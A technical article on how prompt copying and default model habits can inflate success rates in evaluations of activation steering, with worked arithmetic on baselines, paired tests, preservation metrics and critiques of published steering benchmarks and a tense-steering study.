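# Copying the Prompt as a Confound in Evaluations of Activation Steering

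## How a prompt that invites copying can imitate successful steering

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. Researchers use it to give outputs a target property, such as past tense, positive sentiment or being in French, and then count how many outputs have that property. This count can mislead when the prompt leads the model to repeat its input. If the input is already in the past tense, a copy of it will be too, and a scorer that checks only the output will count the copy as a steering success even though the model would have produced it without steering.

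### The steering vector and the update rule

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token position has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that each layer updates by adding its own result. The final hidden state at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token. Steering relies on the hypothesis that many properties of text correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. If so, moving a hidden state along the "past tense" direction should make past-tense words more likely.

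The simplest way to find such a direction needs only two short texts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love" at one layer, and added a multiple of the difference while the model read a new prompt. The unmodified model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but the steered model continued it with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

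Two words are a thin sample, and most later work averages over many texts. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, took the mean hidden state over a set of texts with the target property, such as fantasy stories, and subtracted the mean over a sample of general training text:

v = μ(target texts) − μ(general texts)

The subtraction matters because hidden states in these models cluster around a point far from zero, so the mean of the fantasy stories alone is largely an offset that all texts share. Jorgensen and colleagues listed the tokens closest to each vector. With the subtraction, "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical" were among the closest for fantasy. Without it, "unthinkable" and "enormous" were among the closest for fantasy, science fiction and sport. If a property has a natural opposite, the second set can be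 texts with that opposite.

The steering vector v then enters the computation through one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, h′ is its replacement, and α (alpha) is the steering strength. At α = 0 the model runs unaltered. When α is too large, the text becomes repetitive or fragmented, so researchers usually search over layers and values of α for a setting that works.

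Under this rule, the prompt still affects the output. The hidden state h already contains information from the text so far, including the tense of the most recent sentence and the fact that the pattern continues by repeating that sentence. The output depends on both h and v, and the output alone does not show how much each contributed.

### Why language models copy

A copy prompt asks or leads the model to repeat its input. It can be an explicit instruction, such as "Repeat the following sentence", which models trained to follow instructions mostly do. A pattern of examples can have the same effect without an instruction. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on verb tense and aspect, used prompts in which two sentences each appear twice in a row, followed by a third that appears once. After "He has thought about this."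 the unsteered model repeated the sentence.

Part of the machinery behind this is well understood. An attention head is a component that, at each position, draws in information from earlier positions. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described heads that complete the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. The process takes two steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's hidden state a record of the token just before it.
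2. The induction head, in a later layer, uses those records to find the token that followed the last occurrence of the present one, and raises that token's probability.

After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction heads promote "sat on the mat". They do this for any tokens, even random ones, so they can copy a whole sentence verbatim. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence that induction heads drive a model's use of context in general is causal for small attention-only models but mostly correlational for large ones. The overview *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex but the same in its core principle.

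Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, offer a more direct test on small models early in training. The models had to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. For part of training, they preferred John, the repeated name. At its worst, the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, ranked the right name above the wrong one only 32% of the time. Dahiya and Blondin identified a set of heads that worsened the error and replaced the name those heads read at its earlier mention with a different one. The heads' contribution shifted to the new name, so they were copying the name they read. A head that lowers the repeated name's probability gained most of its effect later in training. A fully trained model may well contain some components that promote copying and others that suppress it, with the balance depending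 on the prompt.

Copying doesn't have to be word for word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified one group of attention heads that copies token by token and another that copies whole words by their meaning. The researchers switched off 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and had the model copy a sentence that begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". The model wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines", which changes the wording but keeps the verb form.

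Models can also repeat themselves without a repeated pattern in the prompt. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences and always took the most probable next token. The models fell into repeating loops in 82% of cases. When the prompt instead showed those same looping sequences twice, the models repeated them every time, but they used a partly different set of attention heads, and their confidence started low and rose with each cycle. A loop in a steered output may therefore be a breakdown unrelated to the input.

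Size is also a poor guide to how readily a model copies. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a test in which copying a nearby example and applying the stated rule lead to different answers. The prompt defines endings for made-up words (-or for "big", -um for "one", -nak for "many"), shows "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for the form of "big many wug". Applying the rule gives wug-or-nak, while copying the nearest example gives wug-or-um. Of 17 models, six put at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability on the copied one, eight put at most 30% on it, and three fell between. Pythia-12B copied, while the far smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not. The test involves copying word endings from an example, not repeating whole sentences on cue, so the results apply only loosely to steering prompts, but they are some reason to check each model separately.

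Some tasks require the output to keep much of the input. A paraphrase should keep the meaning of the original, and a summary of an angry letter should keep the names, the events and quite possibly the anger. An evaluator cannot simply forbid copying in these tasks, because a model that kept nothing from the input would fail.

### When copying counts for the vector and when it counts against it

The effect of copying on a score depends on whether the input already has the target property. If the target is the past tense and the input is "She walked to the station," a verbatim repetition counts as a success. Inputs that have the property before any steering are already-matching items. In a hypothetical test set of 90 sentences, 30 each in the past, present and future, a model that repeated every sentence and was unaffected by the steering vector would score 33% on any of the three targets.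 On a set drawn entirely from past-tense news reports, it would score 100% on the past tense.

When the input conflicts with the steering target, copying lowers the score, so a success is better evidence that the vector works. Klerings and colleagues give the example of steering towards the future tense when the input is "I jumped into the lake." The task calls for the past tense, so a model that copies it faithfully fails the steering test. Turner and colleagues set up a similar conflict by having models continue film reviews in the opposite sentiment, and Jorgensen and colleagues did so by cutting toxic comments in half and steering the continuation towards non-toxic or loving text. Success in these tests is still not proof, because a model may depart from its input without steering, and the first half of a hateful comment can have a harmless continuation. This is one reason why Jorgensen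 and colleagues also ran the model unsteered.

Copying can also earn credit when an evaluation requires something else to stay the same. If "She is driving her car." is steered towards the past but the action must remain in progress, the ideal output is "She was driving her car." A copy of the prompt has the wrong tense but fully meets the second requirement. How much this distorts the result depends on how the evaluator combines the two requirements. Klerings and colleagues counted an output as selective only if it also had the target property, so a copy of a sentence that conflicted with the target earned no credit. Turner and colleagues reported relevance separately, as the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and its continuation, so a continuation that merely repeated the prompt would score near the top. Scores on AxBench, a widely used steering benchmark, also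 include a component of this kind. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) breaks them down into alignment with the target concept, coherence, and relevance to the base prompt. A copy's relevance score would depend on how the scorer treats a response that repeats a question without answering it.

### Words, form and default habits

A model can also copy the form of its input, such as its tense, language, layout or register, without using any of its words. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, tested this with two English constructions, "gave a toy to a man" and "gave a man a toy". They showed a model a sentence in one construction and then had it complete an opening such as "The student sent the". The models used a construction more often after a sentence that used it, even when that sentence shared no words with the opening and was not close to it in meaning. The effect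 was stronger when the opening reused a noun from the earlier sentence. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) reviews earlier experiments, which measured the probabilities models assign to given sentences and found that such effects build up over several examples and carry over from one language to another. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that model outputs also converge on the style of the preceding text, in many cases more than human speakers do.

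Checking for words shared between the prompt and the output can miss copying of features such as tense. Suppose a prompt contains five past-tense examples and the model then writes a past-tense sentence about something else. The sentence may have no words in common with the examples, but its tense may still come entirely from the prompt.

A model's default habits can also imitate successful steering, even when the prompt contains nothing to copy. Klerings and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the open prompt "Generate a single sentence:" and the unsteered model began "The sun was setting over the ocean", which is already in the past tense. When steered towards the past, the model produced another past-tense sentence about a sunset, which the scorer would count as a success even though no vector was needed. The habit depends on small details of the prompt, since "Output a random sentence:" drew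 a present-tense sentence from the same model. Pucci and colleagues included a condition with no earlier sentence to check for such habits. The models then seldom produced either construction, and favoured "to a man" when they did. An unsteered run on the same prompts detects the combined effect of copied words, inherited form and default habits, but it can't identify which of them caused the result.

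### A descriptive name, and three grades of evidence

"Copy-prompt confound" is a description of this problem, not an established term. The nearest established term is "copying bias", which *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) defines as a wrong answer taken from the examples in the prompt. Given "New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →", where the numbers count vowels, a model with this bias answers 1 or 2 instead of 3. In three small older models, GPT2-Small, Bloom-560M and OPT-1.3B, most errors on three simple word tasks were of this type. This definition covers only wrong answers, but copying confounds a steering evaluation when the copied answer is scored as correct, because there is then no error to investigate.

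Work on the reliability of steering has mostly addressed related problems rather than prompt copying. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists loss of coherence, trade-offs with the model's other abilities, and sensitivity to individual samples and prompts. *SteerCheck* (2026) adds that changing only the source of the activations used to build a vector can affect the vector's success. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) comes closest to a remedy by requiring that an evaluation allow easy comparison with an informative baseline.

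Published experiments fall into three grades by how much they reveal about copying. Copying is *measured* where a study reports what the model does on the same prompts without steering, or scores already-matching items separately. It is *possible by design* where the model can copy the target property from the input and the study gives no figures that would separate copying from steering. It is *ruled out by design* where the input lacks the target property. Klerings and colleagues dropped every sentence whose tense or aspect already matched the target. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) instead tested its steered models on generic questions unrelated to the target attribute. That excludes copying but not default habit, since a model may answer a generic question cheerfully without a steering vector.

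"Possible by design" means that an evaluation's design allows copying to inflate a result, not that it did. Without the no-steering figures, the share of the result due to copying is unknown and may be zero.

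## Measures that separate a vector's effect from copying

The success rate in a steering experiment counts both outputs that kept the target property from the input and outputs that gained it. Researchers can separate the two with simple arithmetic if they also score the inputs and run the model without the vector.

### The success formula

Let p be the share of test inputs that already have the target property. The retention rate, k, is the share of these already-matching items whose outputs still have the property. The flip rate, f, is the share of the remaining inputs whose outputs have it. Every success belongs to one group or the other, so

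success = p × k + (1 − p) × f

Copying raises the retention rate, k, and lowers the flip rate, f. A model that copies every sentence exactly has k = 1 and f = 0, so its success rate is p.

Take an invented test of steering towards the past tense in which 60% of the input sentences are already in the past. The model repeats sentences well enough that 95% of these stay in the past, with or without the vector. Of the other sentences, 25% come out in the past tense with steering and 2% without it. The two success rates are:

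- with steering: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 67%
- without steering: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 57.8%

The 67% success rate overstates the vector's effect, because it is only 9.2 points above the no-steering baseline. That gain is an average over all inputs, most of which had almost no room to improve, so it understates the vector's effect on the 40% that could change. Among those, the vector raises the success rate from 2% to 25%, and this 23-point gain multiplied by 0.4 gives the overall 9.2 points.

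The 23 points are closer to what people usually mean by the strength of a vector, and they don't depend on how many past-tense sentences happened to be in the test set. The overall success rate depends on that heavily. Here is the same vector, with the same retention and flip rates, on four test sets:

| Share of already-matching items | Success with steering | No-steering baseline | Difference |
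|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 2.0% | 23.0 points |
| 1/3 | 48.3% | 33.0% | 15.3 points |
| 0.6 | 67.0% | 57.8% | 9.2 points |
| 0.9 | 88.0% | 85.7% | 2.3 points |

Comparisons between studies can therefore be very misleading. A vector with a flip rate of 50% would score 50% on the first test set and look worse than this vector does on the third.

The example assumes that steering leaves the retention rate alone, which it may not. With the subscript 1 for the steered run and 0 for the unsteered run, the full difference is

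gain = p × (k₁ − k₀) + (1 − p) × (f₁ − f₀)

Suppose the vector garbles some sentences and the retention rate falls from 95% to 80%. The success rate with steering is then 0.48 + 0.10 = 58%, almost the same as the baseline. The vector appears to have no effect, although it still changes the tense of many sentences that needed changing. Reporting k and f separately for both runs avoids this mistake and its opposite.

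Even a small unsteered flip rate matters, because it includes both default habits and scoring errors. For example, if an automatic tense tagger wrongly labels a past-tense input as present but correctly labels a slightly altered copy as past, the copy looks like a flip.

### Comparing outputs input by input

Two totals can conceal a good deal of movement in both directions. A closer comparison pairs the runs, so that each input has one steered and one unsteered output. For 1,000 inputs with the rates above, the pairs might divide like this:

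| | Unsteered output has the property | Unsteered output lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Steered output has the property | 560 | 110 |
| Steered output lacks it | 18 | 312 |

The top row adds up to 670 and the first column to 578, matching the two success rates. The 560 inputs that succeed both with and without steering make up most of the reported success but are not evidence for the vector's effect. The evidence comes from the discordant cells, which count the 110 inputs that succeed only with steering and the 18 that succeed only without it.

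McNemar's test compares these two cells. If steering made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to fall into either cell, so a lopsided split is evidence of an effect. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum, here 92² / 128, or about 66. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With only 55 inputs in the same proportions, about seven pairs would be discordant, split six to one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 12.5% of the time. A small test set in which many items already match can therefore show a high success rate but provide very little evidence that steering had an effect.

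The test assumes that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful if many inputs come from one template. When the model samples tokens at random, even two unsteered runs will differ, which adds noise to the test. Always taking the most probable token removes that noise.

The paired table sorts inputs by what the unsteered model wrote, while p sorts them by the input itself. The two sortings mostly match on a copy prompt but differ when the model has a strong default behavior.

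*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, by Pres and colleagues, makes a similar demand. It sets out four properties that an evaluation should have. It should:

1. test open-ended text, because success on multiple-choice questions may not carry over;
2. take account of the model's confidence in its words;
3. allow comparison between different behaviours;
4. compare the result with an informative baseline.

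The researchers hold that steering should be judged by whether behaviour changes on the samples where the unsteered model doesn't already show it. This is the idea behind the flip rate, except that the baseline is the unsteered output instead of the input.

Their own method compares the probabilities that Llama 2 7B Chat assigns to continuations with and without steering. GPT-4 wrote two continuations for each of 50 open-ended prompts, one with the target behaviour and one against it. To focus on cases with room for change, they selected the matching continuations that were least likely under the unsteered model and the opposing ones that were most likely. With inference-time intervention, a truthfulness method, the normalised log-likelihood of truthful continuations rose by an average of 0.08 on the most resistant quarter of the samples and 0.05 on the most resistant three quarters. Inputs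 that need no help dilute the average, which is also why the overall gain shrinks in the invented example.

This method would remove most of the effect of copying. If a continuation is likely because it repeats words from the prompt, it is likely both with and without steering, so the subtraction cancels that part of its score. But the steered model never generates text, so we can't tell from the scores whether it would simply repeat the prompt if it did.

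Probabilities can also reveal an effect that a count of flips would miss. Pres and colleagues steered the model towards myopia, meaning a preference for immediate rewards, on a prompt offering a car now or a better one in a year. The prompt ended "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the", which favours the later car, and the steered model continued with "latter option", a failure if only the text is scored. But "immediate" and "latter" each had a probability of 0.39 as the next word. Without steering, "immediate" wasn't among the ten most probable tokens, so its probability was at most 0.004.

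### What each control rules out

A no-steering run shows that the vector changed the output. Researchers need other controls to find out why, each of which rules out different explanations.

Dropping the already-matching items sets p to zero, so the success rate becomes the flip rate. An output can then no longer count as a success by keeping a property of its input. The model's default habits and copying from example sentences elsewhere in the prompt can still produce successes, so the remaining items still need a no-steering run. Dropping the matching items also prevents the evaluator from measuring the retention rate, so the success rate will not fall if a vector ruins sentences that were already right.

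To compute the input-copy baseline, the evaluator scores the inputs as if they were outputs, which doesn't require a language model. In the invented example, the inputs would score 60%, slightly above the unsteered model, whose copies are imperfect. A high baseline shows a weakness in the test, because a system could do well without changing anything. It doesn't establish that a particular model did so. A later section covers work on sentiment and style that includes published scores for this kind of baseline.

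Adding any large vector to the hidden states may disrupt copying and leave the model to its default behavior, so that a present-tense input comes out in the past even though the vector contains nothing about tense. A random-vector control tests for this by adding random vectors, ideally many, of the same length as the steering vector at the same layer and positions. If these gave a flip rate of 10% in the invented example, 8 points of the 23-point gain would be what any disturbance of that size produces, and 15 would be particular to the steering vector. The experiments on output language described later include this control.

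Random vectors can be too weak a control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to most of the directions the model uses, so it may disturb the model less than a learned vector of equal length. A stricter control is a vector built in the same way for an unrelated property. Pres and colleagues ran a similar test when they applied a sycophancy vector, built to make the model tell users what they want to hear, to truthful and false continuations. The average changes were 0.01 or less. They were testing an earlier suggestion that the vector reduces truthfulness, but the result also shows that adding a learned vector doesn't automatically change this measure.

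Inputs that already have the target property become useful again when the evaluator subtracts the vector instead of adding it. If adding the vector makes past-tense text more likely, subtracting it should make such text less likely, and some past-tense inputs should come out in another tense. If the model were only copying, they would stay in the past tense. The retention rate could also fall because the vector damaged the output, so the evaluator has to check that the outputs are proper sentences in the present or future tense. The method suits properties with a natural opposite, but it is less clear what subtracting a vector for French should do.

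Varying the steering strength extends the same logic. An effect of the vector should start from the baseline at alpha zero and grow as alpha rises, whereas copying that has nothing to do with the vector contributes the same amount at every setting. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built their measure on this. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and attitudes, and two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. For each question they took the model's raw score for the target answer minus its score for the other answer, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, including zero. They then fitted a straight line:

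score difference = c + s × alpha

Steerability is the slope s. A preference that comes from the prompt raises c but does not change s, so constant copying would not be counted as steering. The measure would be less reliable if the vector also changed how much the model copies, because that change would also affect s.

Measured by the slopes for individual questions, the vector moved the answer in the wrong direction on almost half the questions in several datasets. The average over a whole dataset can still be positive in such a case, which is another reason to look at pairs as well as totals.

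Tan and colleagues also found that irrelevant features of the prompt affected how well steering worked. Although they had balanced the data so that the target answer was A as often as B and, where it applied, "Yes" as often as "No", vectors often moved the model more easily towards one letter or word. The favoured letter was B for a dataset on accepting correction and A for one on a model's awareness of what it is. A no-steering baseline doesn't remove this bias, which is in the size of the change itself. In a test of tense, the equivalent precaution is to report the flip rate separately for present and future inputs, or for each prompt template, because a good average might come entirely from one tense or template.

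### Why preservation metrics favour a copy

A vector that turned every sentence into "It was." would have a perfect record on the past tense. To guard against this, many evaluations add a preservation metric, which compares the steered output with a reference text. Three are common:

- **BLEU**, which comes from machine translation, counts the sequences of one to four words in the output that also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and reduces the score of outputs shorter than the reference.
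- **BERTScore** uses a language model to turn each token into a vector that reflects its context. It pairs every token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities in both directions.
- **Sentence-embedding similarity** represents each whole text as one vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two.

If the reference is the input, all three give their highest score to an exact copy. A short calculation with BLEU shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose the input is "She walks to the station." and the target is the past tense. The ideal output, "She walked to the station.", changes one word. Counting the full stop as a token, it shares 5 of 6 single tokens with the input, 3 of 5 pairs, 2 of 4 triples and 1 of 3 sequences of four:

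BLEU = (5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.54

A copy that ignores the vector scores 1.0, while the correct answer loses almost half the available score for making the change the experimenter wanted. BERTScore and sentence embeddings usually penalise such a small change much less, but they can only bring the correct answer's score close to the copy's, not above it.

Some evaluations compare the steered output with the unsteered output instead of with the prompt. On an open question, the two comparisons measure different things, because a good answer doesn't look much like the question. But the unsteered output on a copy prompt is nearly the same text as the prompt, so the two similarity scores will be nearly equal, and reporting both does not provide two independent pieces of evidence. Both scores will also be high if the vector is too weak to have any effect.

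One remedy is to calculate preservation only for outputs that gained the target property, so that unchanged copies don't contribute. Another is to write a reference with the property already changed. The correct output scores 1.0 against the reference "She walked to the station.", while the copy scores 0.54. Writing references takes more work, and a change of style or sentiment may have many acceptable rewrites, but this approach makes the metric match the task.

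### Joint scores and the missing property

Researchers often want a single score that covers both the target property and the rest of the text. This score has to be zero when the target property is absent, because otherwise a steering method can get most of the points by leaving the text unchanged. For example, suppose a copied sentence scores 0 for the target property, 1 for preservation and 1 for fluency. The arithmetic mean is 0.67 even though steering failed completely, while the product, geometric mean and harmonic mean are all 0.

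The result also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after taking the harmonic mean. Suppose half the outputs are perfect copies without the target property, and the other half have the property but keep nothing of the input. Averaging first gives 0.5 for the target and 0.5 for preservation, so the harmonic mean is 0.5, even though no output both has the property and preserves the input. Taking the harmonic mean for each output and then averaging gives the right answer, zero.

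Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, adopted a harmonic mean. Their benchmark covers 500 concepts at each of four model layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Another language model rates each response as 0, 1 or 2 for concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The combined score is

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and is zero if any of the three is zero. Wu and colleagues had tried a single judge prompt that covered the instruction and the concept together. The judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. Three separate ratings prevented this, and the fluency rating was there to stop a model from succeeding with fragments of relevant words.

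The benchmark would therefore give a score of zero to a response that copied an instruction lacking the concept, but it would not catch a copy of an instruction that already contained the concept. The concept judge receives the response but not the instruction, so it cannot discount a concept copied from the instruction. The instruction judge rates only whether the topics are related, so it could give full marks to a response that repeated the question without answering it. A copy of an instruction containing the concept could score 2 out of 2 on all three scales.

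For each concept, the benchmark draws ten instructions at random from a general collection of user requests, so few are likely to mention something as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model's default habits are a more plausible source of credit unrelated to the vector, since some concepts are very broad. For example, many ordinary informative answers would satisfy "Statements about the nature and condition of entities".

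An unsteered baseline would show how much copying could add to the scores, but the main results don't include one, and the 14 steering strengths run from 0.2 to 5.0 without a zero. By the grades set out earlier, copying is possible by design for some concepts. The scores give a rough idea of how much it could matter. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half, yet several weak methods averaged only about 0.1 out of 2. If their mildest setting left the model almost unchanged, the unsteered model can't have scored much more than that. The leading steering method averaged 0.543 and plain prompting 0.894, so points the model would earn without steering are unlikely to explain the gap between strong and weak methods, though they could matter more among the weak ones.

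### A new baseline for each prompt

A no-steering baseline applies only to the prompt and scorer used to measure it, because the model's behaviour without the vector may change with the prompt. *Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors*, a forum post, tested vectors meant to make GPT2-XL talk about weddings. GPT-3 judged whether each completion mentioned weddings, and the scores varied widely with the prompt, which the post describes as having "inertia". Vectors that suited a prompt's context tended to score higher. But the post compares the vectors with one another and does not give an unsteered score for each prompt, so a high score could mean that the context helped the vector or that the model would have mentioned weddings anyway. The second explanation is implausible for one prompt, a line about science and superstition, so mentions of weddings there are much better evidence of the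 vector's effect.

Tan and colleagues found a related dependence when they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Vectors carried over to a new prompt somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. The correlation was weak for Llama and moderate for Qwen. Still, a flip rate measured on an open prompt is a poor estimate of the same vector's effect on a copy prompt, where the unsteered model behaves very differently.

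*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why steering results need to be compared with an unsteered baseline. The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to test steering on eight behaviours, such as refusal and hallucination. Its main measure is the average probability the model gives the target answer. To pass the first stage, a method must raise this probability to at least 0.70, improve on the unsteered model by at least 0.15, and meet requirements on accuracy and stability. On refusal questions, a standard difference-of-means vector brought Llama-2-13B-Chat to 0.75, which is above the first threshold. But the unsteered model was already at 0.67, so the method failed because its gain was only 0.08. It also failed on stability.

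This stage would detect a success rate that came mostly from the prompt. However, the model only has to choose between answers, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when the prompt contains a whole sentence it can repeat.

A later stage is more vulnerable to the copying confound. Ding and colleagues altered the prompts in several ways, for instance by assigning the model a role or by encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of characters. They then divided the steered probability on the altered prompts by that on the original ones. The method passes if the lowest of these ratios is at least 0.80. They call this measure control retention, but it isn't the retention rate k in the success formula. The stress results include no unsteered runs on the altered prompts.

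The ratio includes the model's original tendencies in the control that survived. On hallucination questions, Gemma-7B had a probability of 0.66 without steering and 0.80 with it. If an altered prompt removed the vector's entire contribution but left the model's original tendency unchanged, the ratio would be 0.66 / 0.80 = 0.825, which passes.

Something similar may have happened in the results. In the benchmark's summary, which covers refusal questions, only Gemma-7B with the difference-of-means vector passed this stage. Its probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48 under Base64, a ratio of 0.83. But in the main Base64 results, which cover two behaviours, two steering methods and four models, every probability was between 0.46 and 0.51, about what a model would get by guessing between two answers. Gemma-7B seems to have passed because its score on the original prompts was already close to that level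 and had little room to fall. Llama-2-7B-Chat ended slightly higher, at 0.51, but failed because it had started at 0.77.

The same missing figure makes apparent improvements hard to read. Giving Llama-2-13B-Chat a role raised its steered probability on refusal questions from 0.75 to 0.86. The role prompt may have strengthened the vector's effect, or it may have made the model more likely to refuse without any vector. A better measure would run the unsteered model on both prompts and compare the gains:

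share of the gain kept = (steered − unsteered on the altered prompt) / (steered − unsteered on the original prompt)

This measure would be zero whenever the altered prompt alone produced the whole result. It becomes unstable when the original gain is close to zero, in which case there was little steering to preserve.

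## Steering verb tense while the model repeats a sentence

Copying is usually an unintended effect of the prompt, but Klerings and colleagues made it one of their tasks. They tested whether a steering vector could change the tense of a sentence that the prompt was leading the model to repeat, and they removed the sentences for which a plain copy would have counted as a success. They report few unsteered results, but their design is regular enough that readers can calculate some of the missing baselines with simple arithmetic.

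### Directions for tense and aspect

The experiment covers two properties of English verbs, tense and aspect. Tense is past, present or future. Aspect describes how an event unfolds in time and can be simple ("She drives"), progressive ("She is driving"), perfect ("She has driven") or perfect progressive ("She has been driving"). Neither property has a natural pair of opposites, so the usual method of subtracting one set of texts from its opposite doesn't quite fit.

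Klerings and colleagues instead used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method for separating classes, which finds a direction for each tense and aspect independently. They collected 1,543 labelled sentences, partly from an annotated corpus and partly from GPT-4o, which supplied the rarer verb forms. They ran these through Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, both in versions trained to follow instructions. For each class w, such as the past tense, the direction is

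Cov(h_w)⁺ × E(h_w), rescaled to length 1

where E(h_w) is the mean hidden state of the past-tense sentences, Cov(h_w) is their covariance and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a form of matrix inversion that also works when an ordinary inverse doesn't exist. The covariance term gives less weight to directions in which past-tense sentences vary widely among themselves, as they might with topic, and more weight to what they have in common.

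The researchers then compared three ways of applying the directions. With t for the direction of the target and s for that of the source, meaning the tense or aspect to be replaced, these are:

- target addition: h′ = h + αt
- target addition with source subtraction: h′ = h + αt − αs
- target addition with projection subtraction: h′ = h + αt − (h · s)s

The last formula removes only as much of the source direction as the hidden state contains. In each case, the steering changed the hidden state at one layer, in the last position, every time the model produced a token.

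Subtracting the source, which might be expected to stop the model from copying the old tense, brought no benefit. Full subtraction lowered steering performance by an average of 4% for Llama and 12.5% for Qwen, and projection subtraction mostly just avoided that loss. Klerings and colleagues suggest that full subtraction may change the hidden state too much. Another possible reason is that the hidden states of the prompt sentence's own tokens still encode its tense, and attention heads can read it there regardless of changes at the last position.

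### Three tasks and a scorer that reads the text

The random sentence task used 83 prompts such as "Formulate one grammatically correct sentence:". In the repetition task, the prompt shows two sentences twice each and a third once, so the model repeats the third. The temporal translation task has the same layout, but the second sentence in each pair changes the verb, as when "I have been walking through the park" becomes "I have walked through the park". After two such pairs, the model has to convert a new sentence in the same way. Klerings and colleagues call the last two few-shot tasks because their prompts contain examples of the task.

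To score an output, the researchers fed the text back into the model without steering and applied a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise tense or aspect from hidden states. A probe applied during steering could detect the added vector instead of the tense of the text. The probes were almost perfect on test sentences, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect.

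The paper defines four measures, each a share of all test items:

- **Steering success** counts outputs that have the target property.
- **Degenerate rate** counts outputs that lack a verb or repeat the same word sequences too often.
- **Efficacy** counts successes that are not degenerate.
- **Selectivity** counts outputs that meet the test for efficacy and also keep the other property, so that steering the tense leaves the aspect alone.

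Efficacy is the main measure. Its filter for degenerate output does not catch copying, because a copied sentence normally has a verb and reads well. Preventing copying from distorting the results therefore depends on the choice of test items.

### What the removal of matching sentences achieves

The 281 test sentences come from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests. About 90 are in each tense and about 70 in each aspect. For each target, the researchers excluded the sentences that already matched it, which left 191 for tense and 211 for aspect.

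The appendix does not specify whether these counts are averages over the targets. They equal 281 minus the rounded class sizes. If every sentence has exactly one of the three tenses, the average number left is two thirds of 281, or about 187, so 191 is probably the count for one target or a rounded figure. For aspect, three quarters of 281 is 211, which is consistent with an average. The difference between 187 and 191 is too small to affect the results.

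The class sizes also show what the exclusion prevented. A model that copied every sentence perfectly and was unaffected by the vector would have scored about 90/281, or 32%, on tense and 70/281, or 25%, on aspect. These percentages are not in the paper but follow from its counts. The matching sentences would also have made different results look more alike. The best efficacy in the few-shot tasks was 73%, for Qwen on tense, and the worst was 18%, for both models on aspect. If the matching sentences had stayed in and every one had kept its property, the success formula would have given

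- best: (90 + 0.73 × 191) / 281 ≈ 82%
- worst: (70 + 0.18 × 211) / 281 ≈ 38%

Copying would have accounted for nearly two thirds of the successes in the 38%, and the best result would have been about twice the worst instead of four times.

Klerings and colleagues also filtered the few-shot tasks, keeping only items for which the unsteered model gave a valid answer. In the repetition task, a valid answer is presumably the sentence in its original tense, and the exclusion rule ensures that this isn't the target tense. The no-steering baseline must therefore be close to zero, though the paper doesn't report one. Any success is a change from what the model would otherwise have written, so the efficacy is also the flip rate and the gain over the baseline. Under the grades set out earlier, the task's design rules out copying.

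The filter limits the result to prompts on which the model copies reliably. The paper does not report how many items it removed. Since the counts of 191 and 211 are the same for both models, they probably describe the test set before filtering.

### The missing baseline for random sentences

Steering worked best when the prompt contained no sentence to copy. On the random sentence task, efficacy for tense was 94% for Llama and 96% for Qwen, and efficacy for aspect was 66% and 51%. This task had no input sentences, so the researchers could not exclude matching ones, and they report no success rate without steering. The models might therefore have produced some of the successful outputs without steering.

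Their printed examples show that this happened. They include unsteered outputs for three prompts. Two are the past-tense and present-tense sentences mentioned earlier, and the third is in the future tense ("The new policy will require all employees to undergo a background check"). They also include nine steered outputs, one for each prompt steered towards each of the three tenses. For three of the nine, the unsteered sentence was already in the target tense.

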